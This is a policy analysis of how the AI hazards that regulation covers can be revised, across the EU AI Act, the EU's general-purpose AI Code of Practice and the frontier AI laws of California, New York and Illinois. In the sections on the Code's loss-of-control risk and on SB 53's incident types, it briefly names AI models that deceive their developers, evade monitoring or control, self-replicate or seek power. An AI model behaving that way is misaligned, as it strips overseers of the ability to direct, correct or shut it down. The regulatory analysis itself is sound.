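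The European Union's legislators noted in the recitals, the part of a law that gives its reasons, that Article 112 requires the list of bans to be kept under review, and then pointed to the widespread use of systems that generate intimate imagery. This review clause gave them a convenient justification for reopening Article 5 less than two years after the Act entered into force, but they did not need it. Parliament and the Council can amend the Act whenever the Commission has put a suitable proposal before them.

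In its review, the Commission identified the same gap as lawmakers, who independently considered the hazard urgent. That counts in favour of the Commission's method. But sexual deepfakes were an easy test because they had already caused many visible incidents. It is less clear that the method would identify a hazard not yet in the news.

### Machinery and other regulated products

Apart from the uses listed in Annex III, AI can also be high-risk if it is in a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. For laws in Section A of Annex I, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in those products. For laws in Section B, most of the Act does not apply, and the EU is supposed to build equivalent requirements into the rules for each sector.

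Parliament and the Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left the other eleven entries in Section A. In its March amendments, Parliament had wanted to move every law in Section A, including those on medical devices. It argued that manufacturers faced overlapping requirements that raised costs and created legal uncertainty without improving protection.

AI in machinery must still meet safety requirements after the change. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect those in the AI Act, including risk management, incident reporting and monitoring after sale. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for other regulated products. If the Commission misses that date, there could be a gap in the requirements, because the Act's own duties would no longer apply to machinery.

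For the products still in Section A, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it can limit. Under the European Union's new rule, it may limit a duty only if a product-safety law already gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Limiting duplicate duties makes sense because a manufacturer gains little from documenting the same risk twice. But equivalence may be difficult to judge, since a rule that keeps a device physically safe might not address discrimination. The Commission will have to compare the laws duty by duty.

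Parliament also wanted a narrower definition of "safety component" than the one that became law. Parliament's version would have counted an AI system only if a product needed it to meet EU safety requirements. The final definition also covers a system whose failure would endanger people or property, even if safety is not its main purpose.

### Postponing the high-risk duties

The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready. The duties would have applied six months after that confirmation for Annex III uses and twelve months after it for regulated products, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament removed the link to readiness and kept the two final dates, and the Council agreed.

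Companies no longer have to guess when the Commission will declare the standards ready. But the Annex III duties can no longer start before December 2027, even if the standards are finished early that year.

The European Union's legislators argued that keeping the old date could significantly raise companies' costs because standards and national authorities were running late. This argument is stronger for small companies than for large ones, which can more easily afford their own legal and technical advice. Public authorities and standards bodies were largely responsible for the delays, but people affected by high-risk systems bear the consequences.

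The delay also lets more systems qualify for the exemption for those already on the market, which lasts as long as their design does not change significantly. A provider that has sold or put into service just one unit before the duties begin can keep supplying the same type and model. The start date is now 16 months later, so any hiring or credit-scoring system launched in those months can qualify too. The August 2030 deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities, not those for private employers and banks. Software providers that keep changing their products could soon lose the exemption, which may limit the effect of the delay.

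The delay also makes it harder to keep Annex III up to date. In its review, the European Commission repeatedly said that it needed enforcement experience before it could judge whether uses were missing from the list. It will have no such experience with Annex III for its 2026 assessment and almost none in 2027. A full year of experience will not be available until December 2028. Only about five months later, Parliament and the Council must decide whether to oppose renewing the Commission's power to amend the list.

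## How can the systemic risks named in the EU's Code of Practice be changed?

The AI Office can organise a revision of the Code whenever it sees a reason to, without a delegated act or a vote in Parliament. No published rule sets a procedure for this, a time limit or the evidence needed to add a risk. The Code is voluntary, so an addition would apply only to the companies that agree to it.

The list is in Appendix 1.4 of the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. It defines the four specified systemic risks as follows:

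| Risk | Defined as risks from | What the entry mentions in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents" | Lower barriers for malicious actors, or greater impact, in developing, acquiring and using weapons or materials |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and models that create or improve other AI on their own |
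| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | Automated discovery of vulnerabilities, automated attack code, and attacks at greater scale |
| Harmful manipulation | "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

### What the chapter provides on updating

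The chapter has no clause on changing this list. Measure 1.3 covers updates only to each company's own framework. The closest passage is a recital on interpretation, in which signatories accept that AI develops quickly, so they should read the chapter in light of its purpose, and that they must read it in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act.

In the first two drafts, the drafters promised a section on how the Code would be reviewed and updated, and in the third they put recommendations to the AI Office in an appendix, but the final safety chapter has neither. Instead, in a statement issued with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for that chapter asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. They suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, so that companies could plan ahead, and emergency updates that could take effect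 immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

### From six risks to four

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The final text of 10 July 2025 omits two of them, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination, and words the other four differently.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
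|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Weapons attacks | Weapons attacks, including lower barriers to entry | Attacks or accidents |
| Cyber offence | Offensive capabilities in general | Large-scale sophisticated attacks | Large-scale sophisticated attacks |
| Loss of control | On the list | On the list as "loss of human oversight" | On the list under its first name |
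| Manipulation | Large-scale persuasion, manipulation and disinformation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs |
| Automated AI research | A separate entry | An example under loss of human oversight | Off the list, but a source of risk and partly covered by loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | A separate entry | A narrower entry that excludes intentional misuse | Off the list, but an example for companies to consider |

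The concern in November was that automated AI research could greatly speed up AI development and make the results unpredictable. Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) moved automated research under loss of human oversight. The drafters clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves, although companies should consider them when they analyse risks. This probably explains the move, since automating research is a capability. But the November entry also described a possible harm, which a company could cause with a model it fully controls. Placing automated research under loss of human oversight leaves that case out.

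Discrimination stayed on the list in December, but its scope was narrower. The entry now covered only discrimination that results from a model's own tendencies, for example when many employers or agencies use the same biased model for important decisions. It also excluded the lawful exercise of free expression.

In March 2025, the drafters sharpened the difference between listed and unlisted risks. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required signatories to assess every listed risk, but to assess other risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The drafters also made risk tiers compulsory only for listed risks, after stakeholders told them that tiers might not suit the others.

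The condition about high-impact capabilities is the most likely reason discrimination was dropped. An old and fairly weak model can unfairly reject job applicants, so the danger doesn't depend on the newest capabilities. Another argument for dropping it is that Annex III already covers the most serious cases, such as hiring, but this argument is weaker now than when the drafters finished, because the Omnibus has postponed the duties for those cases to December 2027.

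The drafters' practical criteria explain the outcome less well. In December, they asked whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how to do so. Discrimination would probably have met all three criteria, because researchers have been measuring bias in AI models for years.

Critics objected to the list at each stage. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, warned in its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act*, that the chosen categories would divert resources from risks better supported by recent evidence. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised the December wording on election interference for leaving providers considerable room to decide whether the threshold had been reached. After the third draft, CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the working groups, complained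 that the text had moved further from protecting fundamental rights. The final list of four risks did little to meet these objections beyond defining manipulation somewhat more precisely.

Risks removed from the list could stay in the Code. The November draft only allowed signatories to identify further systemic risks, but the final text requires them to search for such risks and to draw upon a set of examples that includes non-discrimination. AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images also became examples in the final text, after the drafters asked in November how the Code should deal with them and made them additional risks for consideration in December. In 2026, Parliament and the Council banned systems that generate such material, which put these hazards under stricter rules than any of the four risks on the list.

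In a box inserted into the December draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. It pointed out that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. The Commission could then have changed the list by itself, without drafters or signatures, and would also have used it to interpret the law for non-signatories. Outsiders would have had less influence over which risks count. The list stayed in the Code, so changing it requires a revision of the Code.

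### The revision procedure

Article 56 of the AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, including their review and adaptation. The European Commission says in its Q&A on the Code that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The AI Office may also facilitate formal updates in response to new technology, changes in the risks or experience with the rules, and may propose a streamlined process for these updates.

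A review does not have to lead to a revision. The Commission does not say when the two years begin, but if they run from the Code's publication, the first review would be due by 10 July 2027.

The original Code is the only precedent for how a change would be drafted. The AI Office started drafting it in July 2024 and appointed 13 experts to lead the work. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part, and the experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The AI Office is not obliged to repeat this process to add one risk. It could recall some of the experts, appoint others or have its own staff write the text, although signatories might trust a text written by officials less.

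The AI Office and the AI Board then assess whether the Code is adequate (Gil Gasiola, 2025, *The GPAI Code of Practice*). They check whether it covers the legal obligations in Articles 53 and 55. A code could pass with a list of systemic risks that many experts consider too short, because Article 55 requires companies to manage these risks but doesn't name them. The Commission may also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply an EU law.

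This assessment is also a limited check because the AI Office chose the drafters of the first Code and gave them legal advice, so it was judging a text it had helped to produce. The Board, which represents the member states, is more independent than the AI Office.

Much of the procedure remains open:

| Question | What is settled | What is not laid down |
|---|---|---|
| When does a review take place? | At least every two years | The starting date, and whether a review must produce a proposal |
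| What justifies a new entry? | The risk must fit the Act's definition of systemic risk | The evidence needed, and how the risk should compare with existing entries |
| Who drafts the change? | The AI Office facilitates the work | The choice of drafters and the number of consultation rounds |
| Who checks it? | The AI Office and the Board | A deadline for their assessment |
| When must companies comply? | Not before they accept the new text | Any transition period |
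| How can an entry be removed? | By a revision | Any test that the removal must meet |

The Code has no test for removing a risk, so a revision could drop one for any reason that the drafters, the AI Office and the Board accept. By contrast, the Commission can delete a high-risk use from Annex III of the AI Act only if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection.

### Must existing signatories accept a new version?

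The European Commission published the third draft of the Code in March 2025. Its preamble allowed for updates "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign such updates", so a company would have had to sign again before a new risk applied to it. The final safety chapter has no such clause, and nothing has replaced it.

A company that agreed to assess four risks has not clearly agreed to assess a fifth, so the AI Office would probably still have to ask for its agreement. If the company refused, and the AI Office and the Board assessed only the new version of the Code as adequate, its signature on the old version might no longer be a simple way to show compliance. It would then have to justify its methods separately, as non-signatories already do.

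It is also unclear whether a company could accept a new version but leave out one of its risks. Gil Gasiola noted in July 2025 that the Commission had not said whether it would let companies sign up to only parts of the code. xAI has since signed only the safety chapter, but refusing the whole copyright chapter is different from signing a chapter and refusing one of the risks in it.

The need for consent would also make the chairs' proposed emergency updates hard to carry out. An update could not bind companies until they signed it, unless they had agreed in advance to accept such updates. The Commission's Q&A mentions no emergency procedure. The Commission's streamlined process could include one, but the Commission has not described how that process would work.

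A revision also needs someone to notice the hazard and press for a change. The chairs warned in their statement that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work, because staff were always busy with urgent deadlines. They recommended a foresight unit and wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without a foresight unit, the Office is likely to depend on companies, researchers and incidents to learn when the list is out of date.

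### Has a revision begun?

In its Q&A, last updated on 20 July 2026, the European Commission had announced no revision of the Code. More than a year after the Code was published, the Commission still said only that the AI Office may facilitate updates. It is not clear whether the AI Office opened a revision between then and December 2026.

Even if it did, the list has very probably not changed. The original drafters took 238 days to go from first draft to final text, and fewer than 165 days passed between 20 July and the end of 2026. A much faster procedure is possible, but the AI Office would first have had to design it and persuade the signatories to use it.

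### Guidance through the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office can change how companies apply the list of systemic risks more quickly than it can change the list itself. For example, it can do so through the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with the companies that have signed it. According to Digital Magazin (2026), a German online magazine, the Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, and the AI Office published a report on 3 August.

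At the meeting, the AI Office explained that companies' monitoring after release can include data on how people use a model, and that these data feed into the assessment of systemic risks. A company that had tested for harmful manipulation only in the laboratory, for example, now has more reason to look for it in real use.

The Taskforce also discussed marginal-risk clauses, in which a company reserves the right to release a riskier model if competitors have already released models that are about as unsafe. The AI Office said that companies may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It did not present a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is that unsafe, and this judgment may be the hardest part of applying the exception.

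Both points could affect how all four risks are assessed, although the list stayed the same. The Act has its own rules for classifying models, and the Code's safety chapter applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class. Digital Magazin therefore goes too far in suggesting that unexpected patterns of use could move a model into another risk category with additional duties.

Guidance of this kind can clarify a listed risk but cannot add one. If the AI Office used it to stretch a definition well beyond its wording, companies could reasonably object that they had not agreed to the broader meaning, and this would weaken the voluntary system. The AI Office still has some room to interpret the definitions, because signatories agreed in the recital on interpretation to read the chapter in a way that keeps it effective as AI changes.

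The AI Office can also warn about a hazard that isn't on the list. When signatories look for further systemic risks, the Code of Practice requires them to consider relevant information from the AI Office and from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that supports it. They must also consider relevant information from other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A public warning could therefore make every signatory consider a new hazard within weeks, though each company would still decide whether its own model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

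### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can then request information and evaluate the model.

An alert concerns particular models, so the Panel cannot use it to add a general category of risk to the Code. But the Panel could raise an alert about a model that poses a danger outside the four specified risks, even if the company behind it never signed the Code. Repeated alerts about the same danger would give the AI Office a good reason to begin revising the Code.

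The route works well for a risk that experts can trace to a specific model. It is less useful for a risk that builds up across the industry, such as a general acceleration of AI research, because experts may not be able to trace it to any single model.

### Replacement by harmonised standards

The Code may eventually lose much of its importance once harmonised standards exist. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes these as sets of operational rules from European standardisation bodies, such as the European Committee for Standardization. In November 2024, the drafters wrote that the Code "serves as a bridge" until such standards are available. By December they had softened this to "may serve", and the final safety chapter says only that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects.

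If a standard covered the assessment of systemic risks, companies would have good reason to follow it instead of the Code, because only a standard brings a presumption of conformity. The standard might repeat the Code's four risks, list different ones, or describe a general method without naming any risks.

The standardisation body would then decide whether to change the list. The AI Office could ask for a revision of the standard but, unlike with the Code, could not organise one itself. The Act sets no date for this transition, so the Code's procedure will probably apply first to a hazard that appears in the next year or two.

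### Delegated acts that change which models are covered

The Commission's delegated powers over general-purpose models do not extend to the list of risks. Article 51 lets it change the 10^25 threshold for training computation, and Article 52 lets it update the Annex XIII criteria it uses to decide whether to designate other models.

These acts determine which companies have duties, including those that have not signed the Code. If a new hazard came mainly from small, specialised models below the threshold, adding it to the Code would not help, because the safety chapter doesn't apply to those models. Lowering the threshold would cover them, but their providers would then have to assess the existing risks too, even if the models posed none of those risks. Designating individual models would be more precise, but the models would have to meet the Act's definition.

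### An example: automated AI research as a fifth risk

Signatories already have to consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. The loss-of-control entry also covers models that autonomously create or improve other AI, where this could lead to humans losing control. A separate entry for automated AI research would add the danger that AI development outpaces safeguards and regulators, even if people can still direct and shut down every model involved. Signatories would have to define tiers for that danger and could no longer decide that it was not systemic.

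If the AI Office decided in January 2027 to seek such an entry, it would probably go through these steps:

1. It opens a revision, which it can justify by a change in the risks, and decides whether to limit the work to this entry.
2. It appoints drafters or gives the task to its own staff.
3. The drafters write a definition that fits the Act and does not merely repeat the loss-of-control entry.
4. Companies, member states, researchers and civil society comment on the draft, and the drafters revise it.
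5. The AI Office and the Board assess whether the revised Code is adequate.
6. The AI Office invites companies to accept the new version, and those that do so add tiers for automated AI research to their frameworks.
7. Each of these companies assesses the new risk before it releases its next model in the systemic-risk class.

The Act's definition of systemic risk would probably cause the most argument. Opponents could repeat the drafters' point from December 2024 that a capability is not a risk. They could also say that a model which speeds up research inside a company's laboratory lacks the significant effect on the EU market that the definition requires. Supporters could answer that the effects reach the market through the more powerful models that the research produces. To meet both objections, the entry would have to describe a harmful outcome, such as dangerous capabilities arriving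 before anyone has prepared safeguards, and not just faster research.

Measurement would also be difficult. A test can show that a model completes research tasks, but it is harder to measure how much the model speeds up a whole laboratory, where experiments also depend on computing power and human decisions. The companies have the best data on this, but also a commercial interest in automating their research. Some might refuse an entry that could make them restrict a model that gives them a competitive advantage.

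The drafting of the first Code gives some idea of how long changes might take. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, about four weeks on the second and just under three on the third. The final text still appeared more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025.

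| Stage | Fast revision | Revision at the pace of 2024–25 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and choice of drafters | 1 month | 3 months | The first process began in July 2024, and drafting in October |
| Drafts and consultation | 2 months | 8 months | One short round (estimate), or the time from the first draft to the final text |
| Adequacy assessment | 1 month | 2 months | Estimate |
| Acceptance and new frameworks | 1 month | 3 months | Estimate |
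| Total | 5 months | 16 months | |

On these figures, a revision opened at the start of January 2027 would apply to companies in about June 2027 at the earliest, or in May 2028 at the slower pace of 16 months. If the AI Office waited until a review in July 2027 and then worked at the slower pace, the revision would not apply until November 2028. The fast estimate assumes that companies mostly agree with the change. The slower estimate may be too long for a single entry, because the original drafters also had to write rules on copyright, transparency and security.

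Companies might not test for a newly listed risk immediately, because they would first have to develop suitable tests, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most model evaluations. The AI Office might also give them time to adjust. It promised that, for the first year after the duties began, it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not implement everything at once. A similar year for the new risk would delay enforcement until mid-2028, even after a fast revision.

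A revision that adds automated AI research as a specified risk would have to settle whether older models can serve as references for it. The Code lets companies do less testing for a given risk if a new model is about as safe in that respect as a reference model that has already gone through the Code's full assessment. But no existing model has gone through an assessment in which automated AI research was a specified risk. Models released before the chapter's publication can also serve as references, and it is unclear whether a revised chapter would reset that date. Without a rule on this, some companies could rely on a comparison with a model that nobody had properly tested for the new risk.

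During a revision, the AI Office could issue guidance on the existing loss-of-control entry, perhaps within two or three months. It could explain, for example, when a model that trains its successor with little human involvement should count as "autonomously creating or improving" AI. This would cover cases in which human supervision has become too weak to correct the model, but not a laboratory that supervises its models well and still develops new ones faster than anyone can make them safe.

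## Can US states update what their frontier AI laws count as a catastrophic risk?

State legislatures can add or remove a hazard, but only by amending the law. California, New York and Illinois have written almost identical definitions of catastrophic risk into their laws, and none of these laws has an expiry date that would force lawmakers to reconsider. Several agencies must report to the legislatures, and New York's regulator can also make rules, but no agency can change a definition alone.

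| Body | What it may change | First date | Binding or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three state legislatures | Any definition, including catastrophic risk | Any session | Binding |
| California Department of Technology | Nothing itself; recommends changes to who is covered | By 1 January 2027 | Advisory |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Which federal incident-reporting rules companies may follow instead of the state's | No date set | Binding on companies that opt in |
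| New York Department of Financial Services, by rule | How the law works in detail, and extra reporting duties | 1 January 2027 | Binding |
| New York Department of Financial Services, by yearly report | Nothing itself; recommends changes to any part of the law | 1 January 2028 | Advisory |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Nothing itself; recommends changes to any part of the law | By 1 January 2029 | Advisory |
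| Independent auditors in Illinois | Nothing; they check compliance | 1 January 2028 | Compulsory audit, advisory findings |
| California Government Operations Agency | Criteria for approving voluntary AI auditors | By 1 January 2028 | Binding only on auditors that apply |

### What the shared definition leaves out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, limits catastrophic risk to three ways in which a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident:

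- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois contain the same three entries. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

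This list is narrower than the one in the EU's Code. It leaves out harmful manipulation, and it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful oversight. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to find weaknesses in a power company's network, but check each step and launch the attack itself. The Code lists the risk from a model that makes large attacks of this kind much easier, but California's definition probably doesn't cover it. It's less clear whether the definition covers an AI agent that carries out the whole attack after one short instruction, because SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" oversight.

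The California Legislature seems to have had a broader danger in mind. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it mentioned AI-enabled hacking as an example of the risks from malicious use and malfunction, without requiring that the model act alone. But findings only explain why a legislature passed a law and create no duties for developers.

Most duties in SB 53 depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must set capability thresholds for catastrophic risks and publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, and a second definition of the term, in the Labor Code, covers these protections. A bill to add a hazard would have to amend both definitions, or employees who warned of the new hazard might be protected only if the developer had also broken the law.

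### California's yearly review concerns who is covered

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the California Legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions set the computing power and revenue thresholds that determine which companies SB 53 covers. "Catastrophic risk" is not among them, so the department has no duty to consider whether the list of hazards is out of date. It could still describe a new hazard in its report, because SB 53 doesn't forbid this and requires it to consider evidence relevant to the law's purposes as a whole. But this would go beyond the recommendations the Legislature asked for.

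The criteria for the review also have little to do with new kinds of harm. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let developers know early whether the law will apply to them. These criteria suit measures such as computing power and revenue, but make it harder to recommend a test based on dangerous capabilities, because before training starts a company can estimate how much computing power it will use but cannot be sure what the finished model will be able to do.

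Changing coverage could still help if a new hazard came from smaller models. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require further legislation. However, the department has to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier and at well-resourced developers, so a recommendation to cover small companies would not fit its task well.

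Some summaries of SB 53 make the review sound broader or more powerful than it is. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) wrote that the department would recommend "appropriate updates to the law", which could mean any part of it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) correctly named the three definitions. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the review as guidance on which entities the law should cover, but said that the department "may" offer this guidance, when it must. The department cannot update the law itself. It submits a report to the Legislature, which is free to ignore it.

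The department's progress on its first report is unclear. SB 53 requires the department to consider stakeholders' input but not to publish a draft, so its conclusions may not become public until the report reaches the Legislature.

### How soon could a new hazard bind developers in California?

If the department went beyond its task and recommended on 1 January 2027 that the Legislature add cyberattacks people carry out with a model's help, a legislator would have to introduce a bill, both houses would have to pass it, and the governor would have to sign it.

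Most California bills signed in one year take effect on 1 January of the next, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill-tracking page. On that schedule, the new entry would become binding on 1 January 2028, a year after the recommendation. SB 53 shows that this pace is realistic even for a whole new law. It was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, and was signed into law on 29 September, 265 days after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

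A bill with an urgency clause takes effect as soon as it becomes law. Under the state constitution, it needs a two-thirds majority in each house and a statement of why the matter is urgent. The houses must normally wait about a month after a bill is introduced before acting on it, though three quarters of the members can waive the wait. If a legislator introduced the bill in the first week of January and both houses passed it as soon as the wait ended, it could bind developers in early February.

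| Course of the bill | Date on which the new entry binds developers | Time since the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency clause, passed as soon as the normal wait ends | Early February 2027 | About 5 weeks |
| Urgency clause, at the pace of SB 53 | Late September 2027 | About 9 months |
| Ordinary bill, signed in 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 12 months |
| Ordinary bill, delayed until 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 24 months |

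Five weeks is a legal minimum and a poor forecast of how long an update would take. To meet it, legislators would have to agree on a definition almost at once, and companies would have little time to comment. Legislators might pass an update within a few months of a serious attack, but they would more likely follow the ordinary legislative calendar for a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

The two-thirds requirement may not be the main obstacle. FastDemocracy lists 59 members in favour in an Assembly vote on SB 53, more than the 54 needed for two thirds of the 80-member Assembly. However, that bill gave companies time to prepare, and some of those members might not support one that took effect on the day of signature.

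Passing a bill quickly has little benefit without an urgency clause, because a bill signed in May 2027 and one signed in September 2027 would normally take effect on the same day. Waiting for a report can also add a delay. If specialists recognised a hazard in February 2027, just after the first report, and legislators waited for the next one, an ordinary bill would not bind developers until January 2029. But legislators don't have to wait, because any member can propose a new entry without a recommendation from the department.

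Once the amendment was in force, large developers would need to cover the new hazard in their frameworks. SB 53 has no general transition period, so to give companies more time, the Legislature would have to include one in the amending bill. The public might not see any results until a company released its next model, because developers publish their risk assessments in the report that accompanies a release. The Office of Emergency Services could learn more before then, because large developers normally send it a summary every three months of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

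### What the incident reports could add

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the incidents combined and the names of those involved removed. Developers must normally report these incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, and members of the public can also report them.

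SB 53 counts four types of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

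These reports could provide early evidence about hazards already on the list. Loss of control counts as an incident if it injures even one person, and deception counts even if nobody is hurt. Repeated incidents could persuade legislators to reword the existing entries or impose stricter duties on developers.

The reports are much less likely to draw attention to a hazard outside the definition. If a chatbot manipulated thousands of people into harming themselves, the developer might have no duty to report it, because manipulation is not a listed risk and no one would necessarily have lost control of the model. The agency can review reports from the public, but its yearly report covers only incidents that meet the legal definition, so a new hazard's absence from it would be weak evidence that the hazard isn't real.

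The Attorney General must publish a similar yearly report on warnings from employees from 1 January 2027. Developers' safety staff may notice a hazard before it causes harm, so their warnings could be more useful than incident data. But the law protects only warnings about breaches of the law or about catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

Either agency can also send individual incident reports or employee warnings to the Legislature at any time, after considering trade secrets and security. The Legislature could then learn of a serious case up to a year sooner than it would from the yearly reports. Neither yearly report has to include recommendations, so the Legislature would have to work out for itself what to change.

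The Office of Emergency Services also has a narrow rulemaking power. It may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's, and companies may then choose to follow that document instead. A company that does so breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. If that standard covered more types of incident, the company would have to report those too, although the California definition would stay the same. This is not a dependable way to extend the list, because the company can opt out.

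### New York can add reporting duties by rule

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's law. They came about three months after the original was signed, but this is weak evidence of how fast a contested change would move, because she and the legislature had already agreed on the main points.

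The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer it. The office may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed", and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine described the department's rulemaking authority as broad, and it is broader than what the other two states give their agencies.

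The office still cannot add an entry to the list. The legislature defined catastrophic risk by three specific kinds of event, and an agency's rules generally cannot go beyond the statute they implement. But the office could affect how far the existing entries reach, for example by making a rule on when human oversight is "meaningful". A strict rule might cover a cyberattack that an AI agent carries out after one short instruction, since the person who gave the instruction hardly supervised the agent. The office could not extend the list to manipulation this way, because none of the entries mentions it.

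The power over reporting might reach further. The law gives examples, such as information after an incident and plans for sharing information, but doesn't limit the office to these. The office could try to require large developers to publish the results of their tests for harmful manipulation. It could argue that these results are information about the safety of frontier models and that the law exists to make such information public. A developer could answer that the legislature's findings refer throughout to catastrophic risks, so the law's purpose doesn't extend to other hazards, and the courts might have to decide.

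Even if the office won, the rule would only require a developer to publish its results, not to set thresholds for manipulation or reduce the risk. Those results could still help legislators, who often lack the evidence to decide whether a new hazard belongs on the list. New York agencies must normally allow 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a simple reporting duty could apply within a few months.

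From 1 January 2028, the office must also produce a yearly report for the governor and legislative leaders, with incident data and any updates to the law that it recommends. Unlike California's Department of Technology, the office can therefore recommend a new entry in the definition of catastrophic risk as part of its normal work. However, its reporting duty starts a year later than the California department's, and the legislature is equally free to ignore its recommendations.

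### Illinois requires audits but leaves the list alone

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission audits start a year later.

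The Illinois law contains no general power to make rules. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security sets up the reporting system and collects fees from developers. By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, it must report to the General Assembly and the governor on incidents and recommend any updates to the law. As in New York, these can cover the definition of catastrophic risk. If lawmakers waited for the first report, an addition to the definition could not bind developers before 2029.

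Illinois legislators had also considered a review more like California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would have directed the state's technology department to review definitions and standards and recommend updates. SB 315 instead has the emergency agency recommend updates. That agency will also receive the incident reports, so it should be better able to connect proposed changes with evidence of harm.

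The auditors cannot add hazards either. Each year, an auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, risk assessments and disclosure. The auditor also reviews the developer's internal controls, describes any important failures and recommends how to improve compliance. For example, the auditor could point out that the developer had set no usable threshold for biological weapons. An auditor who thought the law should also cover manipulation could mention it, but the developer would have no duty to respond.

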